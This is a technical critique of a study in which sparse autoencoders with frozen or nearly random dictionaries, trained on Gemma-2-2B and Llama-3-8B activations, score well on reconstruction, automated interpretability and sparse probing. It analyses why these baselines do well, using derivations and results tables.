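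Korznikov and colleagues trained the SAEs on the residual stream at layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, using 500 million tokens of web text. The dictionaries had 32 atoms per dimension, for a total of 73,728 for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. All versions used the same hyperparameters and order of training data. At an L0 of 160, they trained each version from three random seeds.

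### How well the baselines reconstruct

| Explained variance at L0 160 | Gemma layer 12, BatchTopK | Gemma layer 12, JumpReLU | Gemma layer 19, BatchTopK | Llama layer 16, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.852 | 0.887 | 0.805 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder, uniform | 0.785 | 0.789 | 0.812 | 0.699 |
| Frozen Decoder, covariance-matched | 0.570 | 0.578 | 0.555 | 0.426 |
| Frozen Decoder, uniform | 0.430 | 0.457 | 0.404 | 0.268 |
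| Frozen Encoder, uniform | 0.475 | 0.609 | 0.562 | 0.424 |
| Frozen Encoder, covariance-matched | 0.112 | −0.017 | 0.523 | 0.408 |

Korznikov and colleagues overstate how well the baselines reconstruct activations when they describe them as matching fully trained SAEs. At layer 12 with BatchTopK, the trained SAE leaves 0.148 of the variance unexplained. The Soft-Frozen Decoder leaves 0.215, or 45 per cent more, and the better Frozen Decoder leaves 0.430, nearly three times as much. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 of the paper's statistical comparisons of explained variance. The Soft-Frozen versions matched a fully trained ReLU SAE, which is an older and weaker design. The gaps were often much smaller on interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing, which the next three sections cover.

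The frozen versions of TopK also scored close to the trained one at layer 12. TopK uses the same number of latents on every token, so the baselines' scores do not depend on being able to vary that number across tokens, as BatchTopK and JumpReLU do.

The Frozen Encoder's results vary the most. A learned decoder can partly compensate for random encoder directions. If the activations were Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$, the average of the activations that make a latent with encoder direction $w$ fire would point along $\Sigma w$, so the best atom for that latent would lean towards directions of high variance. Covariance matching does badly with a frozen encoder at layer 12, probably because a few high-variance directions determine most of the latents' scores, so many inputs activate nearly the same latents.

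Explained variance can mislead when one direction dominates the activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that a single direction held 78 per cent of the variance in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Delisle and Tan trace such dominance to extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions. If Korznikov and colleagues' activations had the same property, a reconstruction could score 0.78 from that direction alone, and the Soft-Frozen Decoder might have captured almost nothing else.

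This probably did not happen. With such a dominant direction, most covariance-matched atoms would lie close to it, and the Frozen Decoder should have explained roughly 0.78 of the variance instead of 0.570. Ghosh and colleagues, who used the same training library, dropped the start-of-text token and filtered out very large activations. Korznikov and colleagues may have done the same.

### How far random atoms can go

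Korznikov and colleagues suggest, but do not claim to have confirmed, that when atoms stay near random, the encoder mainly performs "amortized sparse selection" from an expressive dictionary. In sparse coding, amortized inference means learning one function that returns a code for any activation, instead of running a new search for each (*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*). There are about $10^{494}$ ways to choose 160 atoms from 73,728, so even random atoms offer a useful combination for almost any activation.

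A calculation that is not in their paper gives an idea of how useful. Let $x$ be an activation of length 1, measured from the mean activation, and let $c_i$ be its cosine with atom $i$. If the atoms are uniformly random, these cosines have a standard deviation of only 0.021. The 160 highest average about 0.066, and their squares add up to $S \approx 0.69$. Suppose that the encoder selects these 160 atoms and gives each one the coefficient $s\,c_i$, where $s$ is a constant. The parts of the atoms that point along $x$ add up to $sS$, while the remaining parts point in unrelated directions and partly cancel. The squared error is about

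$$(1-sS)^2 + s^2S,$$

which is lowest at $s = 1/(1+S)$, where it equals $1/(1+S) \approx 0.59$. The reconstruction therefore explains about 0.41 of the squared length of $x$.

This encoder has to learn only the mean, a threshold and the constant $s$. Its directions are parallel to the atoms, as they are at the start of ordinary training. The result holds for nearly any $x$, because the atoms are random and independent of $x$. It predicts an explained variance of about 0.41 at both Gemma layers and 0.30 with Llama's larger dimensions. The Frozen Decoder with uniform atoms and BatchTopK scored 0.430 and 0.404 on the Gemma layers and 0.268 on Llama. Training the encoder on 500 million tokens therefore seems to have improved its reconstructions very little, although it may have changed which latents fire on which texts.

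Covariance-matched atoms reconstruct activations better because more of each atom lies in directions along which the activations vary. The same formula gives a score of 0.570 if the atoms and activations share about 1,200 equally important dimensions instead of 2,304.

A better encoder could find better combinations of uniform atoms, but only up to a limit. The chance that a given set of 160 random atoms captures a share $f$ of $x$ falls very quickly as $f$ rises. With positive coefficients and $f$ above about 0.70, we should not expect even one of the $10^{494}$ sets to succeed. The Soft-Frozen Decoder scored 0.785. BatchTopK can raise the limit somewhat by giving large activations more than 160 latents, but selection from purely random atoms is unlikely to explain this score. The atoms probably improved through the movement that the baseline allows.

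An older precedent comes from image recognition. In *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, Coates and Ng (2011) built dictionaries of 1,600 atoms for small image patches and paired each with several encoders. They then trained a classifier on the codes for CIFAR-10, a standard set of labelled images. With a simple threshold encoder, the best trained dictionary was 79.4 per cent accurate in cross-validation, compared with 78.1 per cent for atoms copied from randomly chosen patches and 73.2 per cent for atoms of random noise. Coates and Ng concluded that choosing a good encoder matters more than training the dictionary.

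Coates and Ng first whitened the patches, which removes correlations between pixels and gives every direction the same variance. Their noise atoms therefore had the same covariance as the data, yet real patches still did about five points better. Korznikov and colleagues did not try the equivalent for SAEs, which would be a Frozen Decoder whose atoms are randomly chosen activations. This baseline would need no dictionary training and would probably be harder to beat than covariance-matched noise.

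### Lazy training

Korznikov and colleagues also hypothesize that SAEs train lazily, meaning that an SAE gets most of its reconstruction from very small adjustments to its random starting directions rather than from learning new ones.

The term "lazy training" comes from Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, who define it more strictly. A network trains lazily if, throughout training, it behaves like its linear approximation around the starting weights. In one experiment, they trained a small network on data generated by three known neurons. Training found the three neurons' directions when the starting weights were small. With large starting weights, the network also fitted the training data almost perfectly, but its weights hardly moved and it did not find those directions. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that much the same happens in SAEs.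 Chizat and colleagues also found that image-recognition networks performed worse when they trained lazily, and doubted that lazy training explains the success of neural networks in general.

The evidence for lazy training in SAEs comes from early in one training run of a JumpReLU SAE with an L0 of 160. After 5 per cent of training, the SAE explained 0.80 of the variance, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most atoms' directions had changed little. After 10 per cent, it explained 0.82. Korznikov and colleagues give the atoms' cosines with their starting directions at that stage as near 0.8 in one part of their paper and near 1 in another.

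These observations do not show the atoms' final positions. The unexplained variance also fell from 0.20 to 0.14 after the first measurement, a 30 per cent reduction, so there was still a good deal to learn at that point.

Comparisons between finished runs suggest that atoms usually turn much further than the 0.8 limit allows. Suppose two SAEs start from different random directions, and an atom in each turns as far as the limit allows towards the same feature. If the feature is perpendicular to both starting directions, the two atoms end with a cosine of about $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$. Even if each SAE had used the atom that started closest to the feature, the cosine would be below 0.5. But matched atoms in the runs by Nelson and colleagues on Pythia-160M had an average cosine of 0.81, so most of them must have turned well past 37 degrees.

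Layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B itself provides weaker evidence. In the BatchTopK runs by Ghosh and colleagues, which probably shared their starting weights, the atoms learned from 5 million tokens had an average cosine of 0.454 with their matches learned from 500 million. If both SAEs had kept their atoms within the 0.8 limit and moved them in unrelated directions, the average would have been at least $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$, and similar movements would have raised it further.

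SAEs therefore probably reach fairly good reconstruction while their atoms are still near their initial values, and the atoms then keep moving. This would explain why the Soft-Frozen Decoder scores well, but it would not mean that a fully trained SAE is lazy.

### How close a restricted atom can get to a feature

Korznikov and colleagues also argue mathematically that Soft-Frozen atoms cannot represent real features. An atom can point exactly along a feature only if the feature has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the atom's starting direction. For one random start in $n$ dimensions, this has probability at most $e^{-n(0.8)^2/2}$. With $n = 2304$ and 73,728 atoms, the probability that any atom can reach a given feature is below $10^{-315}$. They conclude that these SAEs are very unlikely to align with features any better than their starts do by chance, so the strong scores must come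 from efficient combinations of nearly fixed random directions.

The bound is correct for exact alignment, but the conclusion about alignment beyond chance does not follow from it. An atom that cannot reach a feature can still turn a long way towards it. If its start has cosine $c$ with the feature, and it must keep a cosine of at least $\tau$ with its start, then the highest cosine it can reach with the feature is

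$$c\,\tau + \sqrt{1-c^2}\,\sqrt{1-\tau^2}.$$

For a feature perpendicular to an atom's start, $c = 0$, and the limit of 0.8 allows the atom to reach a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. This is about 29 times the standard deviation of a random atom's cosine with a feature. All 73,728 atoms could reach 0.6 at once, each for a different feature, because no atom has to start near its feature. The best of 73,728 random starts typically has $c \approx 0.09$, which raises the reachable cosine to 0.67.

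Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits, using BatchTopK at layer 12 with an L0 of 160. The table lists their explained variance next to the reachable cosines, which come from the formula above and are not in their paper. The first row is the uniform Frozen Decoder, and the last is the fully trained SAE.

| Lowest cosine allowed with the start | Largest turn | Reachable cosine, perpendicular feature | Reachable cosine, best start | Explained variance |
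|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Frozen Decoder) | 0° | 0 | 0.09 | 0.430 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.691 |
| 0.90 | 26° | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.734 |
| 0.80 | 37° | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.785 |
| No limit (fully trained) | any | 1 | 1 | 0.852 |

Letting atoms rotate up to 18 degrees from their starting directions raises explained variance by 0.26, while removing the limit adds only another 0.16. An atom can gain a component of 0.31 in a learned direction, about 15 times the typical value by chance, even if it keeps a cosine of 0.95 with its start.

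Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered scores only from 0.659 to 0.637 for sparse probing with one latent, and from 0.728 to 0.681 for causal editing. Korznikov and colleagues take this as evidence that these evaluations are insensitive to whether an SAE has learned meaningful atoms. But even the 0.95 limit allows a substantial learned component, so the Frozen Decoder is a better test of that claim.

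Partial alignment raises a puzzle about reconstruction. Suppose that each active feature has one atom with a cosine of 0.6 to it, and that the rest of the atom is random. With the best scaling, the reconstruction would explain only 0.36 of the variance, because the random parts add noise. If $g$ atoms lean towards the same feature and fire together, their random parts partly cancel, and the share becomes

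$$\frac{0.36}{0.36 + 0.64/g},$$

which is 0.69 for four atoms and 0.80 for seven. A Soft-Frozen SAE could therefore reconstruct well by spreading a feature over several latents, although 160 active latents would then cover fewer features. Training could also choose atoms whose random parts happen to be useful, so this is only one possible explanation.

Ordinary SAEs seem to do something similar with the dominant direction that Delisle and Tan studied. In each of their TopK SAEs, between 38 and 106 latents jointly reconstructed that direction, though each latent's atom was only partly aligned with it. These latents almost never reappeared in another run. In the four models they tested, removing only the part of an important latent's contribution that was perpendicular to the dominant direction did 88 to 100 per cent as much damage as removing the whole contribution. We would expect this if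 the perpendicular parts normally cancel.

Korznikov and colleagues do not report how far their Soft-Frozen atoms move towards the atoms of a trained SAE. One could test this by training Soft-Frozen SAEs from different seeds, removing each atom's component along its initial direction, and matching the remainders between runs. Agreement well above chance would mean that the SAEs had learned common directions from the activations despite the limit on how far each atom can move from its initial direction.

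### How random each baseline is

The Frozen Decoder is the only baseline with a random dictionary. Its uniform atoms contain no information about the activations, and its covariance-matched atoms reflect only which directions vary most. But the encoder has about 170 million freely trained weights, and these determine which texts activate each latent.

The Soft-Frozen Decoder is much less random than it sounds, because up to 36 per cent of each atom's squared length can lie in a direction learned in training, and the encoder is unrestricted. A latent could in principle detect a feature as well as one in an ordinary SAE even if its atom had a cosine of only 0.6 with that feature. That atom would be a miss at the usual thresholds of 0.7 or 0.8, so a feature match rate near zero would not show that the SAE had learned nothing about the features.

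The Frozen Encoder learns its atoms without restriction, but each latent fires only when the activation extends far enough along a fixed random direction. Training can change how often a latent fires, but not the direction it responds to. A high score from this baseline is therefore the strongest evidence that a dictionary can do well on a test of when latents fire without learned encoder directions. The Frozen Decoder is the stricter comparison for a test of the atoms themselves.

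## Why latents of random dictionaries can look interpretable

Automated interpretability scoring measures how well a language model can use a short description of a latent to predict when the latent fires. Researchers use it because an SAE has too many latents for people to describe by hand. The score depends only on which texts activate the latent, not directly on the latent's atom, which explains much of why SAEs with nearly random atoms score well.

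### How the scoring works

Korznikov and colleagues scored each SAE in four steps:

1. They picked 200 latents at random, leaving out any that almost never fire.
2. For each latent, they collected up to 15 of the texts that activate it most strongly.
3. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, read these texts and wrote a short description of what they share, such as "math expressions".
4. A separate GPT-4o-mini model received the description and 100 test texts, of which 50 activate the latent at various strengths and 50 are random texts that do not. It predicted which ones activate the latent.

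In this form of the test, called detection, the score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing gives 0.5. In fuzzing, the judge sees texts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. In simulation, the oldest form, the judge predicts how strongly the latent activates on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true values.

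None of these tests changes anything inside the network. A latent that fires on every mention of Paris can score close to 1 even if the network doesn't use that direction. Paulo and Belrose (2026) make the same objection to simulation in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, calling it entirely correlational.

A high score does not rule out other dictionaries either. In the earlier example with dogs and labradors, both codes consist of latents that are easy to describe, so both would score close to 1, although only one contains the features that generated the data.

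The description can also be much too broad. Suppose a latent fires only on citations of Supreme Court cases, which occur in 0.1 per cent of texts, and its description is "legal writing", which fits all of those texts and 2 per cent of the others. The judge gets 99 per cent of a balanced test right, but only about one in twenty of all the texts that fit the description activates the latent. Random texts are easy negatives because few of them are related to the latent's subject.

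### The scores of the frozen baselines

With BatchTopK and an L0 of 160, the fully trained SAE scored 0.90 on average. The Soft-Frozen Decoder, whose atoms must stay within 37 degrees of their random initial directions, scored 0.88 in the results section of Korznikov and colleagues' paper and 0.87 in the abstract. Each figure comes from a single training run.

The difference may be real but small. If the scores of individual latents have a standard deviation of 0.1, which is only a guess, the difference between two averages of 200 latents has a standard error of 0.01. The gap is then two or three standard errors, before we allow for variation between training runs. Scores also depend on the test texts. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored SAE latents on Pythia-160M with texts from four sources, and the average detection score ranged from 0.655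 to 0.688, a wider spread than 0.02.

The near-tie shows that a high score is possible when no atom has moved far from its random start. Even so, the Soft-Frozen latents may well detect what their descriptions claim, because their encoder is unrestricted.

The Frozen Encoder keeps the encoder directions random, and because the score depends on these directions, it does not match the trained SAE. Only about 30 per cent of its latents scored above 0.7. This is a modest standard, since a description scores 0.7 if it identifies half of the activating texts and wrongly accepts a tenth of the others.

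Still, 30 per cent of 200 latents is about 60, and guessing would not be expected to produce even one score above 0.7 on 100 texts, so some random directions do have a describable meaning. This is probably because the learned threshold is high. With 160 of 73,728 latents active, an average latent fires on about one token in 460, so it responds only to the activations that extend furthest along its direction. A trained language model tends to give related words similar activations, so the tokens furthest along even a random direction will sometimes share a theme.

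Korznikov and colleagues show a few example latents from the Soft-Frozen Decoder and the Frozen Encoder, with themes such as future deadlines, measurements, and kindness. They chose these from the best-scoring latents, so the examples don't show how common such latents are. They also compared trained SAEs on the image model CLIP with SAEs whose weights were entirely random, by looking at the images that activate each latent. Some trained latents at layers 3 and 9 had clearer themes than the random ones, but many trained latents at layers 5 and 7 were also ambiguous.

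### The random directions of 2023

The Frozen Encoder's low scores agree with an older comparison. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues compared the scores of latents from their SAEs on Pythia-70M with those of single neurons, random directions, and directions found by principal component analysis and independent component analysis, using 150 directions of each kind.

In the simulation test, GPT-4 wrote a description of each direction from five 64-token fragments on which the direction was highly active. GPT-3.5 then used that description to predict the direction's activity on five other highly active fragments and five random ones. The learned latents scored far higher than any alternative in the early layers, but their advantage shrank with depth and almost disappeared in the last layer.

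Cunningham and colleagues' random directions were a weaker control than the frozen baselines because no other parameters were trained alongside them. They only replaced negative values with zero, so a typical random direction would be active on roughly half of all tokens, whereas an SAE latent has a learned bias that keeps it off most of the time. A few hundred similar tokens are much easier to describe than half of all tokens, so the comparison did not separate the effect of learning the directions from the effect of firing rarely.

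Cunningham and colleagues were aware of the problem and repeated the test for principal and independent components with a limit on how many could be active at once. The limit accounted for only a small fraction of the SAE's lead. They did not repeat the test for random directions. The Frozen Encoder is close to that missing control, since its directions are random but its thresholds are learned, and it too scores well below a trained SAE.

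The two papers therefore conflict less than they seem to. In the 2023 SAEs, the encoder directions and the atoms were the same vectors, so a test of when latents fire was also a test of the atoms. Most later SAEs learn the two separately, so a high score can be evidence that the encoder has learned something without being evidence about the atoms.

### Random networks

The frozen baselines keep a trained language model and randomise part of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) instead trained ordinary SAEs in full on language models with random weights. If the latents of such an SAE score well, a high score cannot show that the language model has learned the concepts in the descriptions.

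They used models from the Pythia family with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, each in five versions:

| Version | Weights | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Step 0 | Original values before training | Original values before training |
| Re-randomised, with embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of the learned ones | Random, likewise |
| Re-randomised, without embeddings | Random, likewise | Learned |
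| Control | Learned | New random noise each time a token occurs |

An embedding is the vector that represents a token at a model's input. In every version except the control, the same token always gets the same embedding, even if that embedding is random.

For each version and layer, Heap and colleagues trained a TopK SAE with 32 active latents and 64 latents per dimension on 100 million tokens. They sampled 100 latents, and the language model Llama 3.1 70B wrote and judged a description of each. Their main measure was fuzzing, which they reported as an AUROC, the probability that the judge ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so random guessing again scores 0.5.

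In Pythia-6.9B, the curves for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control was close to chance. Detection scores showed a similar pattern. In the smallest models the random networks scored relatively low, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. This trend helps reconcile the result with earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, in which the same kind of score clearly distinguished trained single-layer networks from random ones.

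Heap and colleagues suggest that scores rise with model size because a larger SAE can have more specific latents, but one of their own checks counts against this. On Pythia-1B, they also trained SAEs with only two latents per dimension and four active at a time. These reconstructed the activations clearly worse than the full-sized SAEs but had similar interpretability scores. The check also shows that the score depends little on whether an SAE captures most of what is in the activations.

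The benchmark paper *SAEBench* (2025) reports a related comparison between trained and untrained versions of Pythia-1B, using SAEs with about 16,000 latents on layer 10. The trained network had a slight advantage in automated interpretability and a larger one on most tests that use labelled concepts. So the two networks may not tie exactly, but the difference is small given that one of them has learned nothing.

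### What the random networks' latents respond to

The example latents from Heap and colleagues help explain the result. In one random network, a latent fires on "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and the company name Stark Raving Solutions. Another fires on "lat" in a Los Angeles Times web address and in the surname Dovlatov. A latent in an untrained network fires on "papers" when it refers to sandpaper, essays or vehicle documents. By contrast, a latent at layer 8 of the trained model fires on "Development" and "Authority" in texts about economic development.

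To measure this difference, they added up each latent's activity on each token across its top examples and computed the entropy of the resulting distribution. Entropy is zero if all the activity falls on one token, and three bits if it is spread evenly over eight. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models. It was usually lower in the random models and did not grow in the same way, and it was high throughout in the control.

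In Pythia-6.9B, the trained and random networks also differ in the scores of individual latents, which the averages do not show. Latents that respond to many different tokens tend to score poorly in the random networks, but some in the trained network still match their descriptions well, as we would expect of a latent for a concept. Heap and colleagues treat the entropy of the tokens a latent responds to as a first attempt at measuring abstractness, and they do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones. Entropy is an imperfect measure, because the control's latents have the highest entropy but are meaningless.

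Structure in the text can survive a random network because each position in a text holds one token out of tens of thousands, which makes the input extremely sparse. Suppose that the input is $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ is a sparse code and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. A random weight matrix $W$ turns this into

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon .$$

Multiplying by $W$ changes the atoms to the columns of $WD$ but leaves the code unchanged, so a latent that could detect the word "papers" before the multiplication may still detect it afterwards. The residual stream preserves the token even more directly, because it is a running sum that still includes the token's embedding.

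Random networks may also create sparsity. Heap and colleagues passed synthetic sparse data and Gaussian noise through a small random network and trained SAEs on the inputs and the outputs. The SAEs could represent the sparse data with much sparser codes than the noise at the input, but most of this difference had disappeared at the output, which suggests that the network's outputs are fairly sparse whatever the input. Word vectors also became easier to encode sparsely after passing through a random network.

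They leave open which mechanism matters more for language models, but the control gives a strong hint. It has the trained weights and lacks only a consistent vector for each token. Its latents score close to chance, so sparsity created inside the network is not enough to produce latents that a description of the text can predict. The input must also identify which token is present.

In chess, by contrast, Karvonen and colleagues, whose work Heap and colleagues discuss, found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones. A rare word in language often coincides with a concept, but a useful idea in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare and does not correspond to a single symbol in the input.

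The high scores can still be accurate. A latent that fires on "papers" does detect that word, as its description says. But the score is not evidence that the network learned the concept.

### Attempts at a better score

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined whether the judge needs the description at all, using stored fuzzing tests for 500 latents of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia, a public website about SAE latents. The activating examples were usually cut so that the token with the strongest activation was in the middle. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked was right 97.9 per cent of the time, averaged over positive and negative examples, compared with 83.8 per cent for the language models that had read the descriptions. Chen had to reconstruct the marks' positions from the software's code, but a rule that ignores position and only counts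 the marks was right 96.9 per cent of the time.

Chen found a similar flaw in delphi, the software on which Heap and colleagues based their fuzzing tests. The flaw probably does not explain their result, because the same software would have given the control's examples the same flaw, yet the control scored close to chance. Detection also gave similar curves for trained and random networks, and these rules cannot inflate its scores because it shows the texts without marks. Chen also found no good evidence that the judges exploited the marks. The practical recommendation is to report the judge's score alongside the best score that a rule can reach without the description.

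Scores for individual latents are also hard to reproduce. van der Ben and colleagues varied the source of the texts, the random choice of examples, the wording, and the model that writes the descriptions. For every type of score they tested, these choices together accounted for more of the variation than the SAE's architecture did. When they drew new random examples from the same source, the ten latents with the best detection scores overlapped with the previous ten about as much as expected by chance. The average over many latents is more stable, so the comparison between 0.90 and 0.88 is sounder than any claim about which individual latents are interpretable.

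Paulo and Belrose evaluate latents without using descriptions. In their intruder test, a judge sees five texts, four of which activate a latent, and has to pick the one that does not. Guessing succeeds 20 per cent of the time. When they did the task themselves on 105 latents, they succeeded 64 per cent of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores correlated with theirs at 0.83. They also propose a version that needs less compute, which measures whether a small text-embedding model places the activating texts close together.

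Among the older methods, their results favor fuzzing over detection, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.48 with the human intruder scores. But van der Ben and colleagues found detection the most stable method and fuzzing unreliable under every change they made. A latent that fires only on "Stark" would also pass the intruder test easily, so the test would not by itself separate trained from random networks.

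Harder negative examples address the problem of broad descriptions. Delisle and Tan include texts on which the latent does not activate but another latent with a similar atom does. A judge given the description "legal writing" would then have to reject other legal texts. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes the reverse test, in which a model writes new texts to fit the description and researchers check whether those texts activate the latent. In the Supreme Court example, most new texts written to fit "legal writing" would not activate it.

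The ordinary interpretability score can miss this kind of inconsistency. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) compares prompts containing a noun with the same prompts after an adjective is added. Some latents that fire on the original prompt stop firing when the adjective is added. Their average interpretability scores are similar to those of latents that keep firing and to those of randomly chosen latents.

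*CE-Bench* (2025) replaces the language-model judge with pairs of contrasting stories about the same subject. Part of its score is the largest difference in any latent's average activity between the two stories. This maximum is taken over the whole dictionary, so a large SAE is more likely to contain a latent that differs by chance. Frozen baselines would therefore be a particularly useful comparison.

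*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares latents with existing human labels for photographs of birds and everyday scenes. Its scores for matching latents to labelled concepts fell sharply when an untrained SAE or random activations replaced the trained SAEs. One older measure barely changed, and another gave the untrained SAE a higher score than the trained ones. But an untrained SAE is easier to distinguish from a trained one than the Soft-Frozen Decoder is, because the untrained SAE's encoder has learned nothing.

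## Why random dictionaries do well on sparse probing

Sparse probing measures how well one or a few latents can predict a human-labelled concept, such as whether a biography describes a nurse. An automated interpretability score averages over randomly chosen latents, so a dictionary full of meaningless latents scores badly. To do well on sparse probing, a dictionary needs only one useful latent per concept, which researchers pick from tens of thousands.

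### How the test works

Korznikov and colleagues used the procedure from *SAEBench*, which has three steps:

1. Encode 4,000 labelled training texts and 1,000 test texts of at most 128 tokens, and average each latent's value over the tokens of a text.
2. For every latent, compare the mean value on positive training texts with the mean on negative ones. Keep the $k$ latents with the largest differences.
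3. Fit a logistic regression (a standard linear classifier) to those $k$ latents, and report its accuracy on the test texts.

The 35 yes-or-no tasks come from five datasets. They cover professions in short biographies, product categories and sentiment in Amazon reviews, the language of European Parliament proceedings, the programming language of code on GitHub, and the topics of news articles. Top-1 accuracy uses one latent and top-5 uses five. Guessing gives 0.5. One failed baseline on Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and scored exactly 0.500 on both measures, presumably because its latents never fired.

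The selection step does not always find the best latent. Suppose two latents have normally distributed values. One averages 10 on positive texts and 8.5 on negative ones, with a standard deviation of 5, while the other averages 2 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The first is selected because its means differ more, but it classifies only 56 per cent of texts correctly, against 84 per cent for the second. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, point out this weakness and cite evidence that rescaling the latents before selection helps when $k$ is below 32. A top-1 score can therefore understate what a dictionary contains.

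All three steps use only the codes, not the atoms. Chanin confirmed this by shuffling the atoms of a trained SAE among its latents, which changed its top-5 accuracy only from 0.858 to 0.857. Learning the atoms can affect the score only by changing which encoder the SAE learns alongside them.

### What a random direction can read

If a linear probe can read a concept from the activations, a random direction can usually read a little of it too. Suppose that the activations of positive and negative texts form two round clouds of equal size, with centres $d$ standard deviations apart. The best linear probe looks along the line between the centres and has accuracy $\Phi(d/2)$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. A latent that reads a direction with cosine $c$ to that line has accuracy

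$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{|c|\,d}{2}\right).$$

If $d = 3.3$, the best probe is right 95 per cent of the time. If the activations also vary equally in 100 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.1 with the line between the centres, which gives an accuracy of 0.57. Several random directions together do better, because $k$ of them capture on average $k/100$ of the squared distance between the centres. Accuracy is about 0.64 with five directions and about 0.88 with fifty, even though none were chosen to match the concept.

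The Frozen Encoder projects activations onto random directions, and the earlier calculation for random atoms suggested that the Frozen Decoder's encoder gains little by using other directions. The probing scores are consistent with this. When the frozen directions are uniformly random, top-1 accuracy is 0.700 for the Frozen Decoder and 0.682 for the Frozen Encoder, averaged over the three sites and two architectures that Korznikov and colleagues tested.

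### The best of 73,728 latents

Korznikov and colleagues attribute the baselines' scores to the size of the dictionary. They argue that among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with a concept by chance. Such a correlation will hold on separate test data if the latent's direction happens to lie near the concept's, but not if it is an accident of the training sample.

Accidents of the training sample cannot explain a test accuracy of 70 per cent. Suppose texts are labelled by coin flip, so that there is no concept to find, and the 73,728 latents vary independently. With 20 training texts, ten of each label, the latent with the largest mean difference between labels would classify about 85 per cent of them correctly. With 4,000 training texts, the figure would be about 53 per cent. In both cases, its accuracy on new texts would be 50 per cent.

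Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, measured this kind of inflation on real activations. They scored each coordinate of four language models by how well its sign separates a set of 50 tokens from the rest of the vocabulary. A coordinate picked in advance would score little more than 0.5 on a random set. When they took the best coordinate for each random set, 5 per cent of the sets scored above about 0.63 to 0.65, depending on the model. Because they chose and scored the coordinate on the same tokens, a real concept has to beat this level.

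The second kind of chance does raise test accuracy. In the example with 100 dimensions, the best of many random directions lies much closer to the concept than a typical one:

| Random latents to choose from | Cosine of the best with the concept | Accuracy on new texts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| 2,304 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| 73,728 | 0.42 | 0.75 |

With 4,000 training texts, the sampling error in a latent's mean difference between the classes is about 0.03 standard deviations, while the true differences are typically ten times larger. Choosing a latent using the training texts therefore finds one of the best, and it is about as accurate on new texts. With only 20 training texts, the chosen latent would be about 90 per cent accurate on those texts but right only about two thirds of the time on new ones.

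This model overestimates how well random dictionaries do, because a real latent has a threshold and discards most of the information along its direction. An average latent fires on only one token in 460, so it never fires on about three quarters of 128-token texts. The Frozen Encoder's best top-1 accuracy with BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B was 0.638. *SAEBench* reports 0.65 at the same layer for a baseline that chooses among the 2,304 coordinates of the residual stream, presumably one at a time. Choosing from 32 times as many random directions brought no visible gain there, so dictionary size alone does not explain the scores.

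Chanin got a similar result with an SAE that had entirely random weights, 16,384 latents and a single threshold set to match the trained SAE's L0. Its top-5 accuracy was 0.744. The Frozen Encoder, which has learned thresholds and more than four times as many latents, scored 0.731 with BatchTopK and 0.747 with JumpReLU. The two papers used somewhat different sets of tasks, but an encoder with random directions seems to reach about 0.74 at this layer with or without further training.

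### The frozen baselines' scores

The table gives top-1 accuracy at an L0 of 160, with the standard deviation over three training seeds. For the Frozen Decoder and the Frozen Encoder, it shows the better of the uniform and covariance-matched versions.

| Site and architecture | Fully trained | Soft-Frozen Decoder | Frozen Decoder | Frozen Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma layer 12, BatchTopK | 0.721 ± 0.026 | 0.659 ± 0.035 | 0.692 ± 0.014 | 0.638 ± 0.013 |
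| Gemma layer 12, JumpReLU | 0.704 ± 0.031 | 0.672 ± 0.036 | 0.702 ± 0.009 | 0.652 ± 0.015 |
| Gemma layer 19, BatchTopK | 0.806 ± 0.032 | 0.758 ± 0.037 | 0.730 ± 0.020 | 0.722 ± 0.026 |
| Gemma layer 19, JumpReLU | 0.813 ± 0.028 | 0.736 ± 0.042 | 0.727 ± 0.017 | 0.701 ± 0.016 |
| Llama layer 16, BatchTopK | 0.766 ± 0.039 | 0.752 ± 0.046 | 0.709 ± 0.012 | 0.713 ± 0.010 |
| Llama layer 16, JumpReLU | 0.798 ± 0.034 | 0.768 ± 0.040 | 0.685 ± 0.011 | 0.682 ± 0.014 |

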